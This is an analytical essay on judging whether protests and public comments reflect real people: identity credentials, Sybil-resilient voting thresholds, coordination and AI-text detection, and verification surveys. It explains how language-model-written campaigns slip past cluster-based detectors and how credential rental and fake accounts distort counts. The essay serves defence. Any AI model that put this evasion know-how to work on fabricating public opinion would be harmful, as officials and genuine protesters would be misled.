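In October 2026, World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but full proof of humanity still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World also offers easier checks based on a selfie or a government document, and each organization using it decides which level to require, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) explains. A selfie check would give an administrator little assurance that each voice belongs to a different person.

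Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, adopted the technology the same month. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that a blue badge on a Zoom call will show that the participant is human and is the person they claim to be. That is useful against fraud, but an anonymous protester needs to prove they are human without revealing who they are. The government of British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

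Almost everybody has irises, so in principle the Orb excludes fewer people than a passport check does, but an administrator that required it today would exclude nearly everyone. Making credentials optional would not fully solve this, because the administrator might still discount complaints from people who chose not to verify themselves.

### Selling and renting a real identity

In 2023, fraudsters offered iris scans of people in Cambodia for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. It isn't clear whether the scans were genuine or ever worked. World said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. Its main concern was people selling World IDs they had already verified, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*.

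At $30 each, 20,000 credentials would cost $600,000, about 60 times the price of the same number of copied names in the net neutrality campaign. The company with $100 million at stake would still break even if the credentials raised its chance of success by 0.6 percentage points. So the check would price out pranksters and small businesses, but not a large company.

The usual defense against the sale of credentials is to make them expire, or to make holders prove regularly that they still control them. World calls the Orb scan a one-time process, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. But when people later verify themselves on a service such as Zoom, an app uses the phone's camera to check them against the encrypted record, as Nusca describes. This should make credentials harder to sell, because the buyer doesn't have the seller's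 face, but an owner can still rent one out by looking into the camera whenever the renter asks.

Account rental seriously damaged Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person exactly one identity. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena verified that its members were human, but hidden pools of accounts still grew quickly. A few pools were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most of them and, at best, paid people to prove periodically that they were unique. Because Idena required regular re-authentication, people could earn recurring payments instead of selling an account once. Three entities came to control about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), a forum post about the research.

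Idena paid rewards to every account, which gave people an ongoing reason to collect accounts. A petition site wouldn't provide that reason, but an organizer with money at stake could. A secret ballot makes bought votes unreliable because the buyer can't see what the voter did, and an administrator could accept objections privately for the same reason. This works for a consultation but not for a march, because a march is meant to be seen.

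### Can a count ignore fakes?

Whichever check the administrator uses, some fake voices will get through, and it won't know which ones they are. Ideally, it would count voices in a way that made the fakes useless. Voting theorists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. Vincent Conitzer, Makoto Yokoo and others have studied such rules, but the work has mainly produced impossibility results, according to *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020).

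Suppose a rule counts the votes for and against a road toll without knowing who cast them, and an extra vote for one side never helps the other. If one resident votes for the toll, one votes against, and the toll survives, then it must also survive against two opponents or a million, because otherwise the single opponent could have won by inventing the rest. If the toll falls instead, by the same reasoning it must fall however many people support it. So once each side has at least one vote, the number of votes can't affect the result. The definition leaves few rules to choose from, and one of them is to toss a coin whenever people disagree.

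The argument assumes that extra names are easy to create, so it is another reason to make creating them difficult. Some designs assume that this problem has already been solved. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects should decide whether it keeps running by spending tokens for or against it. The formula adds up the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the total, so that many small contributors outweigh one rich one. In the paper's example, five supporters who spend 4 tokens each count for 100, and a lone objector who spends 36 counts for 36. If the objector split the 36 tokens equally among three names, they would count for 108 and win. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes each participant is a distinct person.

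### How many fakes a vote can survive

In 2019, Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon took a more modest approach, accepting that fakes would have some effect and setting two conditions to limit the damage. *Safety* means that fakes can't change the status quo against the will of the real people. *Liveness* means that the real people can still change the status quo if they want to, whatever the fakes do. Meir and colleagues, who include all three, later restated the rule in a simple form, which is to add some virtual votes for the status quo and then take a majority.

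To see how many virtual votes are needed, let σ be the share of voices that are fake, and suppose for now that everybody votes. The real people make up 1 − σ of the total, so a majority of them is anything over (1 − σ)/2. The worst case for safety is that every fake supports the change. The count then shows the real supporters plus σ, so the administrator can be sure that most real people want the change only if total support exceeds

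(1 − σ)/2 + σ = (1 + σ)/2

Adding virtual votes equal to a share σ of the real count has exactly this effect. If 20% of the voices are fake, a change needs more than 60% of all voices.

The worst case for liveness is that every fake opposes the change. All the support then has to come from real people, who are only 1 − σ of the total, so the share of them who must agree is more than

(1 + σ) / (2(1 − σ))

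| Fake share of voices (σ) | Support a change needs, more than | Real people who must agree if all fakes oppose, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100%, which is impossible |

Fake accounts do little harm when they are a few percent of the total, but at 20% they can give 25% of the real people a veto. If the three entities in Idena had voted together while everyone else voted freely, their 19% of accounts would have had nearly that effect, even though each account belonged to a real person.

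A cleverer rule would not move the one-third limit. Take 300 voices, of which 100 are fake, and suppose that 200 favor a change and 100 oppose it. Perhaps all 200 real people want the change and the fakes oppose it, in which case liveness requires the change to pass. Or perhaps the real people are split 100 to 100 and the fakes have joined the supporters. Then there is no real majority for the change, and safety requires it to fail. The two situations produce the same count. **Once a third of the voices are fake, no way of counting can both protect real people from the fakes and let them change policy.**

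### When most people stay silent

Real consultations never include everyone. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting program in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible residents took part.

Let μ be the share of the whole population, fakes included, who are real but silent. In the worst case all of them oppose the change. The change is then safe only if its supporters, fakes included, exceed (1 + σ)/2 of the *whole population*, just as before, but now they all have to come from those who spoke. The real people who spoke make up 1 − σ − μ. They can reach the threshold without help only if 1 − σ − μ is greater than (1 + σ)/2, which simplifies to

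3σ + 2μ < 1

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better. With 10% fakes, the silent share has to stay below 35%. They give 10% and 35% as a pair that works, but it lies exactly on the limit, which their theorem rules out. If 10% are fake and 20% are silent, a change needs about 69% of the votes cast, or about 79% of the real people who vote if the fakes oppose it. If half the population is silent, the condition fails even without fakes, because the silent half could all be on the other side.

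The limit is looser if the people who speak are a random sample of the real population. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fakes must make up less than a third of the voices that arrive, however few those are. A system in which silent people delegate their votes can also restore the one-third limit, though Meir and colleagues prove this only for choices along a line, such as the level of a toll, when voters are chosen at random and each silent person delegates to the voter with the nearest opinion.

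Protesters are almost never a random sample of the public. They are the people who care most, who have the most free time, or whom an organizer contacted. An administrator therefore can't infer what the majority wants from the size of a crowd, though the size can still be evidence that something is wrong.

The administrator also has to estimate σ, and asking people doesn't always help. The South Coast district contacted about 175 people and received five replies, three of them denials, according to Planning Magazine. About 2% of those comments were false if everyone who stayed silent was genuine, and about 99% if none of them was. A 2% share would hardly affect the threshold, while 99% would make any count worthless. One reason to check identities at the start is to avoid having to make this guess.

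### Is the status quo safe?

Meir and colleagues note that a high estimate of σ errs on the side of safety. This is true by definition, because keeping the status quo is safe in their framework no matter what the real people want. An administrator that ignored every protest would therefore count as perfectly safe, no matter how many harmful policies it left in place.

Protest is usually aimed at the status quo, so the virtual votes count against the protesters and help whoever profits from the existing policy. A company defending that policy could also add fakes of its own. If they made up 20% of all voices, the company would need only a quarter of the real people on its side to block a change. It could also plant obvious fakes among the protesters to make the administrator raise its estimate of σ and demand more support for any change. An estimate of 30% would require 65% support, even if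 every remaining voice was genuine.

Protest organizers sometimes defend the status quo, and keeping it can be dangerous. The South Coast email campaign opposed new rules that the district expected to save lives, so virtual votes for the status quo would have counted on the campaign's side.

An administrator with governing powers can also create the status quo. If it introduces a toll on Monday, the toll is the status quo by Tuesday, and opponents need a supermajority to remove a policy that never had majority support. The designer could instead give the virtual votes to the arrangement that existed before the disputed decision, until the new policy has won a vote, and the algebra would work equally well.

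Chandra and colleagues go further and make permission temporary. Their AI agent loses its computing power unless net support stays above a set margin in each period, and starting it takes at least as large a margin as keeping it running. Applied to policy, this would stop an unpopular toll from staying in place only because it already exists. It would also let people shut down a useful service by inventing objectors. Chandra and colleagues limit their scheme to agents whose effects are reversible, and reversibility also seems the right test for choosing a fallback. Suspending a toll for a month costs some revenue, but suspending water treatment for a month could kill people, so the existing arrangement should get its extra votes there.

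Even with these adjustments, the framework treats the majority opinion of real people as the right answer to a yes-or-no question. But a genuine grievance may belong to only a few people. If a toll ruined 300 shopkeepers in a city of a million and nobody else minded, their protest would fall short of every threshold in the table, including the one for a city with no fakes.

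## Judge coordination without treating organization as fraud

An identity check can show that 20,000 messages came from 20,000 people, but not whether those people made up their minds separately. Signs of coordination can help answer that, but nearly every effective protest has an organizer. Unions, churches and tenants' associations tell their members when to turn up and suggest what to write, and an administrator that treated this as fraud would exclude them all.

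Software will probably have to make the first judgment about which messages belong together. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) reports that a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles drew 700,000 comments, and suggests that agencies could use AI to process comments on that scale. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of those comments, it would cast doubt on up to 35,000 people.

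### How campaigns give themselves away

Repeated wording is the easiest clue to coordination to find. Software strips links, hashtags and punctuation from each message, then looks for messages that are identical or nearly so. Timing is another clue, because people acting on the same instruction often post within minutes of one another. Account histories can help too. If the same 300 accounts praised a power plant in March and attacked a road toll in June, and seem to have nothing else in common, somebody may be directing them.

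Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. Supporters copy templates, a television report prompts thousands of people to write on the same evening, and union members may have backed the same causes for years. Several clues combined over a long period are much better evidence. Two accounts that once posted the same sentence may belong to people who read the same leaflet, but if they have posted the same sentences within a minute of each other forty times in six months, they probably take their text from the same source.

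Hired participants' lack of effort makes astroturfing easier to detect. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns on several continents and found remarkably similar patterns in all of them. It attributes these patterns to participants who don't care about the cause and so do little to create distinctive personas or vary what their accounts do. The paper argues that such patterns are hard to hide, since any campaign has to coordinate its messages and few organizers can supervise their workers closely.

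*Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* identifies state-sponsored trolls without using the text of their posts, relying instead on the sequence of their sharing activity and the reactions they get from other users. This approach should still work if a campaign changes its wording, but a local campaign using residents' ordinary accounts may look nothing like a foreign troll operation. *Network-informed Prompt Engineering against Organized Astroturf Campaigns under Extreme Class Imbalance* describes another difficulty, which is that known campaigns make up too little of the available data to train a detector easily.

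### When every message is different

Many older detection methods group messages with similar content into clusters and watch for a cluster that suddenly grows. If a language model words every message differently, the messages may never form a cluster. *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* showed that even GPT-Neo, a freely available model that is primitive by today's standards, could generate campaigns that evaded the best cluster-based detectors of the time.

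The other clues also weaken when real people post the AI's text from their own accounts. Kunst and colleagues list the traditional signs as duplicated messages, bursts of activity, thin account histories and little interaction with other users. A resident who has used the same account for ten years has a long history and real friends on it, even if the AI wrote the latest post.

Careless operators still leave traces. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reconstructs how the operators of one AI-driven influence campaign generated their texts, using repetition between the texts and prompt instructions that leaked into the published versions. An administrator should look for leaked instructions, but should not expect a competent opponent to leave them.

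Another approach is to classify each message as human- or machine-written, then look for patterns in the results. Grimme (2026) tested this in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in *PLOS ONE*, by planting GPT-written messages in streams of real ones, so that the correct classifications were known. Of the detectors he compared on individual messages, RoBERTa, a language model that can be trained to classify text, performed best. He then combined the detectors' results by time, user and topic, which recovered clear patterns of what he calls "micro-campaigns" in the synthetic campaigns. When he applied the approach to messages from the 2024 US presidential election, he found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

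To see why combining results helps, suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In an ordinary hour, 1,000 people write about a toll, and the detector flags about 50 of their messages. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 70. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written messages, the detector flags about 140. The administrator still can't tell which 50 or so were wrongly flagged, but it can be fairly sure something unusual happened that hour.

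A patient organizer can avoid this by posting one message an hour for 100 hours, which adds about one flag to the usual 50. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study of the same problem, found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial content at once.

The planted campaigns are better evidence than the election data, for which nobody had a list of the artificial messages to check against. An AI-written message also isn't necessarily fabricated, since someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a toll still has the complaint. As more people write this way, a rise in AI-written text will become weaker evidence that a campaign is under way.

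### Why a good detector still flags many genuine messages

In a hypothetical case, an administrator receives 100,000 messages, 5% of which are fabricated, meaning the supposed senders never agreed to them. Its detector catches 90% of the fabricated messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
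| Total | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

More than half of the flagged messages are genuine. Genuine messages outnumber fabricated ones 19 to 1, so the small percentage that the detector wrongly flags is more than the number of fabricated messages it catches. If the administrator deleted every flagged message, it would cut the fabricated share from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also silence 4,750 people. That harm outweighs the benefit if the messages are votes on a change, because a fabricated share of 5% only raises the support the change needs from 50% to 52.5%, by the rule in the previous section.

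The administrator can often get the information it needs without deleting any messages. If F is the number of fabricated messages, the detector should flag 0.9F + 0.05(100,000 − F) messages. Setting this equal to the 9,250 flagged gives F = 5,000, so the administrator can estimate how many messages are fabricated without knowing which ones. This would also give the fake share, σ, used in the voting rule. But the estimate depends heavily on the detector's error rates. If the detector really flagged 9% of genuine messages, the same 9,250 flags would imply only about 300 fabrications.

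Better detectors exist, at least for spotting AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI writing. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing. It remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem more human. It was the only one that could wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human texts while still reliably catching AI text. In the example, a rate of 0.5% would reduce the genuine messages flagged from 4,750 to 475, and about 90% of all flags would be correct. But if only 0.5% of the messages were fabricated, about half of the flags would be wrong again.

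An organizer can also choose a model that the detector has never seen. *When Detection Fails* (2025) criticizes much of the research for assuming that the defender knows which model wrote the text, or even has access to it. The paper studies models fine-tuned, or trained further, to write like people on social media. Tests on popular commercial models may therefore overstate how well detectors would work against a campaign that uses its own model.

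An average error rate can also hide whose messages are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 2,000 of the 95,000 genuine messages are copies of a letter from a tenants' association. A detector that looks for repeated text could flag all 2,000 and still wrongly flag less than 5% of genuine messages overall. Detectors that look for AI writing have a different bias. Kunst and colleagues warn that requiring proof of human authorship would discriminate against people who rely on AI for accessibility, such as non-native speakers.

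### Real supporters acting on instructions

Even a perfect detector of fabricated messages would leave the harder problem of people who mean what they say but say it when and how an organizer tells them to. *Trend Alert* (Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) documented this in India's 2019 general election. The researchers joined more than 600 WhatsApp groups supporting the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and found evidence of 75 campaigns to push a hashtag onto Twitter's list of trending topics.

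A message to the group gave the hashtag, date and time, and linked to a Google document of, on average, sixty ready-written tweets. One campaign, #ModiMeinHaiDum, praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi's strength and was due to begin at 9 a.m. on March 19. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the prepared tweets. The hashtag was trending across India by 9:30 and stayed on the list until 5 p.m. The campaign had 46,000 tweets by the end of the day, but only 416 users had posted from the document.

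Of the 75 campaigns, 69 trended nationally, and other media picked up 32. The average campaign had 141 participants who copied the prepared tweets, though others may have joined in their own words. Twitter's trending list responded to bursts of posts, so a small group could get a topic onto it by posting at the same time. An administrator that measured public feeling by trending topics would have the same weakness.

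The campaigns were easy to recognize because so many participants copied and pasted. Jakesch and colleagues compared the campaign hashtags with hashtags for India's 50 largest cities, which were unlikely targets for manipulation. Every campaign hashtag had more than 20% repeated content, not counting retweets, and almost none of the city hashtags did. The researchers then searched for other hashtags that known participants had used and found 1,131 with more than 20% repeated content, including 624 with more than 35%.

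Some organizers had asked people to "please alter it a bit." Many of those people didn't, but a language model would make the changes for them, and the 20% test would then miss the campaign.

The participants don't appear to have been hired, since the researchers found no evidence of payment and most people joined only one or two campaigns. But a committed core, the 3% of participants who joined more than five campaigns, posted 21% of the prepared tweets. Of the 50 most frequent participants, 16 described themselves as members of the BJP's social media wing. For 42 campaigns, the prepared tweets were also available in Modi's official app, which ties the party to those campaigns. The sample covers only groups that supported the BJP, but the researchers also found versions of the method in groups supporting the rival Congress party.

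Twitter's rules prohibited coordination for "artificial engagement" but allowed people to coordinate to express support or opposition. Twitter had suspended accounts belonging to people whom Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign paid to post, but by August 2020, Jakesch and colleagues had seen no significant action against participants in the Indian campaigns. They had little doubt that the occasional participants' support was genuine, but they didn't consider the campaigns grassroots movements because an organization in the background was choosing the message.

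### Mouthpieces or a kind of union?

Kunst and colleagues describe two views of people who post centrally written messages under their own names. In the less flattering view, the participant is a "cognitive proxy," or mouthpiece, who consents to the message but no longer decides what it says or when to post it. Kunst and colleagues think the deeper wrong may be that the audience believes it is hearing many independent citizens when it is hearing one hidden organizer. If so, it hardly matters whether the participants wrote their own words.

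On another view, coordinated posting is ordinary people pooling their influence, as workers do in a union. Many residents may oppose a company's plans, but if they are scattered, paid advertising can drown out each of them. Posting together may get them noticed. AI can also help people who have a clear opinion but can't write a persuasive letter. Under an authoritarian government, releasing thousands of messages at once can protect dissidents, because nobody has to go first and the authorities can't easily punish everyone.

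Kunst and colleagues don't treat the two views as equally strong. They say the union comparison is credible only if four conditions are met. Poorly funded groups must have access to the tools on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who is behind an instruction and who pays for it. They must also be able to change the text substantially. The organizer must be identifiable and subject to the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. Kunst and colleagues conclude that the commercial systems meet none of these conditions.

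The Indian campaigns do somewhat better. Participants could rewrite the tweets, and anyone who found the tweets in Modi's app could guess who was behind them. But the WhatsApp organizers were mostly anonymous behind phone numbers, and people reading the tweets couldn't tell that a campaign had supplied them.

An administrator doesn't have to decide whether such people count in every sense, because it can use their messages for two purposes. If it wants to know how many residents oppose a toll, a sincere supporter who copied a letter counts as one person, just as a voter who follows a party's recommendation still has one vote. If it wants to know whether the toll is doing harm, 20,000 copies of the letter may contain little more information than the original. **The same message can deserve full weight as an expression of support and very little as independent evidence.**

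### Discount the dependence, keep the messages

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much information is in a set of related observations. Let each message be a noisy signal of how harmful a policy is, and let r be the correlation between the errors in any two messages. When r is 0, each sender makes separate mistakes, and these tend to cancel out in a large crowd. When r is 1, everybody makes the same mistake. The average of n messages is then as reliable as the average of

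n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20,000 messages and a correlation of only 0.01, the result is about 100.

| Messages | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 167 | 67 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 952 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

However many messages arrive, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.01, an organizer who has already sent 20,000 messages gains almost nothing by sending another 980,000 free ones. No sender has to prove their innocence, because every message is kept and only the group's effect on the administrator's estimate is reduced.

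The administrator has to apply the discount to each campaign separately. Suppose 500 people write independently about a toll and a campaign sends 20,000 related messages. Treated separately, the two groups carry as much information as 500 + 100 = 600 independent messages. If the administrator instead pooled all the messages and applied the average correlation, the total would be only about 105, so someone could bury the 500 independent complaints by sending copies.

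Worse, the discount gives even honest organizers a reason to hide their coordination. A union that openly sends 20,000 letters gets credit for 100. If it split the same letters among 100 apparently unrelated groups, with 200 letters each, it would get credit for about 6,700. The designer could reduce this incentive by giving declared campaigns a benefit, such as a guaranteed hearing for their best evidence, and by discounting concealed connections more heavily.

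Some theory supports treating a coordinated group as a single voice. In *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination*, Battaglini and Bénabou model several interest groups that each know something relevant to a policy and try to influence the official who decides it. When the groups can share information and coordinate their actions, the result is the same as with one lobbyist. But separate groups aren't automatically more informative. In one possible outcome, they all lobby even when they have no good reason to, and the official ignores them unless every group joins in.

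### When people have a good reason to speak alike

The main objection to the discount is that people who suffer the same harm make similar complaints. If brown water comes out of the taps in 300 homes, the administrator will receive 300 similar complaints on the same day, possibly on a form that one neighbor photocopied. It would be wrong to treat their similarity as suspicious.

The formula doesn't require this, as long as r measures shared *mistakes*. The complaints resemble one another because the water is brown, and each household has looked at its own tap. Copies of a letter predicting that a new rule will cost $7 billion are different, since few senders could have checked the figure, and if it is wrong, they are all wrong together. The administrator should therefore ask whether these people would have made the same complaint if the policy had been harmless. Similar wording is only weak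 evidence about that. The best evidence is how often similar campaigns have turned out to be right, but a new administrator won't have that record.

Talking to one another can also make protesters better informed. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) studies petitions and protests as ways to pool information scattered among citizens. If each citizen's information is too imprecise, even an enormous crowd can't inform the policymaker. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini) predicts that sharing information within social groups can overcome this limit. In laboratory and online experiments, sharing changed people's decisions about whether to protest and led policymakers to make more efficient choices.

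What similar information does to turnout depends on how easily the administrator gives way. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* explains this with two people deciding whether to work on a joint project, and the same reasoning applies to two neighbors and a harmful toll. Say that getting rid of the toll is worth 1 to each of them and protesting costs 0.5. If both protest, the toll goes. If only one does, it goes with probability q. A neighbor who has learned that the toll is harmful believes with probability P that the other has learned it too and will protest. The expected benefit of joining in is

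(1 − q)P + q(1 − P)

The first part is the difference the neighbor makes if the other protests, and the second part is the difference if the other stays home. With a stubborn administrator (q = 0.2), raising P from 40% to 80% increases the benefit from 0.44 to 0.68, so protesting becomes worthwhile. With an administrator that gives way easily (q = 0.8), the same increase in P reduces the benefit from 0.56 to 0.32, so the neighbor stays home and hopes the other will go.

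Evidence from real protests is also mixed. In Russia, cities where people got their news from the same platform had more protests. In an experiment in Hong Kong, learning that others planned to protest made people more inclined to leave the protesting to them.

A small turnout among people who share the same news may therefore mean that they trusted others to go, especially if the administrator has a reputation for listening. The administrator should weigh this possibility against the benefit described earlier, that shared information can make turnout more informative.

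### Reward agreement between opponents

Another way to limit what an organized group can achieve is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes to correct or explain posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people with different rating histories find it helpful. Such rules are called *bridging rules*.

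The core of the Community Notes method is a formula that predicts how a person will rate a note:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all of these from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term explains its popularity, and its helpfulness score stays low. To score well, a note needs support that people's viewpoints don't explain.

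A simple version for petitions would divide the signers into two groups that usually disagree, such as drivers and cyclists, and score each petition by the number of signatures from whichever group signed less. A petition with 6,000 drivers and 100 cyclists would score 100, while one with 800 drivers and 700 cyclists would score 700. The first petition's organizer could not raise its score by mobilizing another 20,000 drivers.

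But a bridging rule also makes a fake supporter far more valuable in the group where real support is scarce. The organizer could beat the second petition by adding 601 fake cyclists. At $30 for each black-market iris scan, that would cost about $18,000. The organizer would also have to give each fake a convincing history as a cyclist.

An administrator that required agreement across groups would also give organized opponents a way to bury a complaint. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated raters to test the Community Notes algorithm, which has a similar requirement. It found that the algorithm suppressed many helpful notes even without an attack, and that bad-faith raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could block helpful notes they targeted.

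Isolated minorities lose most under a bridging rule. If the 300 shopkeepers ruined by a toll all belong to one group, their petition scores zero. A very small minority may not even register as a group, because the software identifies the divisions that explain the most disagreement, and those are usually between large blocs. If drivers and cyclists enthusiastically agreed to put a waste depot next to a small Traveller site, the rule would score that as strong consensus.

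A designer can avoid some of this harm by adding weight to a grievance when different groups agree on it, but not subtracting weight when they don't. The shopkeepers' messages would then be discounted only for dependence, and at a correlation of 0.01 they would count as much as about 75 independent complaints.

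## Check the grievance without relying on the crowd

If 300 households complain of brown water, the quickest check is to run a tap. Protest organizers can't control the result, though they control much of what an administrator sees in a protest, including the names, the wording and the timing.

Outside evidence can restore some of the influence that genuine protesters lose to manufactured protest. In the earlier worked example, staged crowds were so common that a protest left the probability of harm at only 27%, below the one third at which the administrator withdraws a policy. Suppose the administrator then tests for the harm, and the test is positive for 80% of harmful policies and 10% of harmless ones. A positive result raises the probability from 27% to 74%, and a negative result lowers it to about 7%. A protest that is too weak to get a policy withdrawn can therefore still help by prompting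 the test.

To check a grievance, the administrator can ask the people whose names are on the protest, ask people who did not join it, and measure the alleged harm.

### Ask the people whose names appear

Staff at the South Coast air district first examined the language patterns and metadata of the 20,000 emails it had received, according to Planning Magazine. They then contacted about 175 of the people named on the emails. Staff asked whether each person had sent the comment or authorized somebody else to send it, Government Technology reports. Five people replied, and three of them said they had not. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

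That was correct. Three out of five is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If 15% of the emails had been false, five random replies would include three or more denials 2.5% of the time. If 95% had been false, three or fewer denials would be equally rare. If the five people were typical, the result looks bad for the campaign, because even the low figure would mean about 3,000 false emails.

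The sample may have been biased from the start if staff contacted the senders whose emails looked most suspicious. The other 170 didn't reply, which could have biased it further in either direction. Someone whose name was stolen might delete an email about a rule they had never heard of, or might be angry enough to answer at once.

For a margin of error m, the number of replies needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

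where p is the share of false messages. The worst case is p = 0.5, and a margin of five points then takes about 385 replies, almost regardless of the size of the crowd. At the district's reply rate of one in 35, it would have had to contact about 13,500 people, or two thirds of all the senders.

The Wall Street Journal ran larger surveys in 2017. With the research firm Mercury Analytics, it surveyed 345 people named on comments about a rule requiring financial advisers to act in their clients' best interests. Fifty replied and 20 of them disowned their comments, according to InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017). In WUNC's *'WSJ' Analysis Shows Fake Comments Submitted To Government Agencies* (2017), one of the Journal's reporters said the survey had left out comments with letterheads that seemed legitimate, so the 40% doesn't apply to all the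 comments the agency received. The Journal also contacted 2,757 people named in the net neutrality comments, and 72% said they hadn't posted them, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said*.

| Comments | People contacted | Replies | Denials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast appliance rules | about 175 | 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Financial advice rule | 345 | 50 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
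| Net neutrality | 2,757 | 2,757 at most | 72% | 70% to 74% if everyone replied |

These intervals account only for sampling error. A much bigger survey of the net neutrality comments shows that nonresponse can also badly skew the results. Startup Policy Lab, a San Francisco think tank, took six random samples of about 86,000 comments each and emailed the addresses on them, according to The Parallax's *Stolen email accounts used to target the Net neutrality repeal, study finds*. Among people who replied about comments favoring repeal, 88% said they hadn't sent them, compared with 4% for comments opposing it. Jeff Kao, who led the survey work, reported on HackerNoon a "huge discrepancy" in response rates. Most of the replies came from supporters of net neutrality, so only 16% of all replies were denials.

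New York's attorney general later found that about four fifths of the comments were fake, including more than nine million that *supported* net neutrality. The 4% figure left out nearly all of those, because many of the supposed senders were invented and couldn't answer email. Techdirt notes that messages to the crudely faked addresses on that side often bounced. An administrator should therefore count undeliverable addresses as evidence instead of dropping them from the sample.

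Pursuing a small sample hard is usually better than emailing a large one. Suppose the administrator picks 200 senders at random, follows up by letter, telephone and a knock on the door, and gets 160 answers, of which 30% are denials. Even if all 40 silent people would have given the same answer, the share of denials among the 200 must lie between 24% and 44%. With 385 replies from 13,500 emails and the same 30%, the silent majority could put it anywhere between 1% and 98%. **For checking a crowd, a high reply rate matters more than a large number of replies.**

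The administrator should also find its own way to reach people. An organizer who invented the senders may own their email accounts and can then confirm every message, so a postal address from an official register is much safer. Comments often include no contact address. At eight of the ten agencies studied by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, most comments had no email address, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021). GAO set out to email more than 10,000 presumed commenters (GAO, 2019). Where comments had an email address, between 5% and 30% of the presumed commenters, depending on the agency, said they hadn't made the comment, and between 48% and 87% confirmed it. At the agency with the fewest confirmations, at least 22% gave neither answer. Some people may not remember a comment they sent years earlier.

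Showing people the full text of their comment, as Startup Policy Lab did, should help them remember it. The administrator could also ask whether they agree with it, which would catch letters that an AI tool had rewritten. But a sender's confirmation doesn't show that the complaint is justified. GAO points out that US agencies must consider the substance of a comment and not who sent it, and checking the substance requires other evidence.

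### Ask people who did not protest

A random survey of the whole population avoids the organizer's contact list. In the South Coast district, a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would have shown the level of opposition to within about three percentage points, if most of them had answered.

The results of such a survey would still depend on who wrote the questions. "Do you support a rule that would cost $7 billion?" and "Do you support a rule that would prevent 2,500 deaths?" would get different answers about the same proposal. The administrator has an interest in the result when people protest against its policy, so somebody else should choose the wording.

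A random survey will usually miss severe harm to a few people. If a toll ruins 300 shopkeepers in a city of a million, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 1,000 residents won't include any of them. Including ten would typically take a sample of about 33,000. The survey would correctly show that almost nobody minds the toll, but not whether the shopkeepers were right. To check their complaint, the administrator should draw a separate random sample from the city's register of businesses, including shops that haven't complained.

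Unlike survey respondents, randomly selected residents on a panel such as a citizens' assembly have time to hear evidence, question both sides and change their minds, so they are less likely to react to a slogan. A panel of 100 is even less likely than a survey to include one of the ruined shopkeepers, but it can call them as witnesses. The panel can use the protest to find these witnesses, even if nobody trusts the size of the crowd.

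### Survey answers from AI

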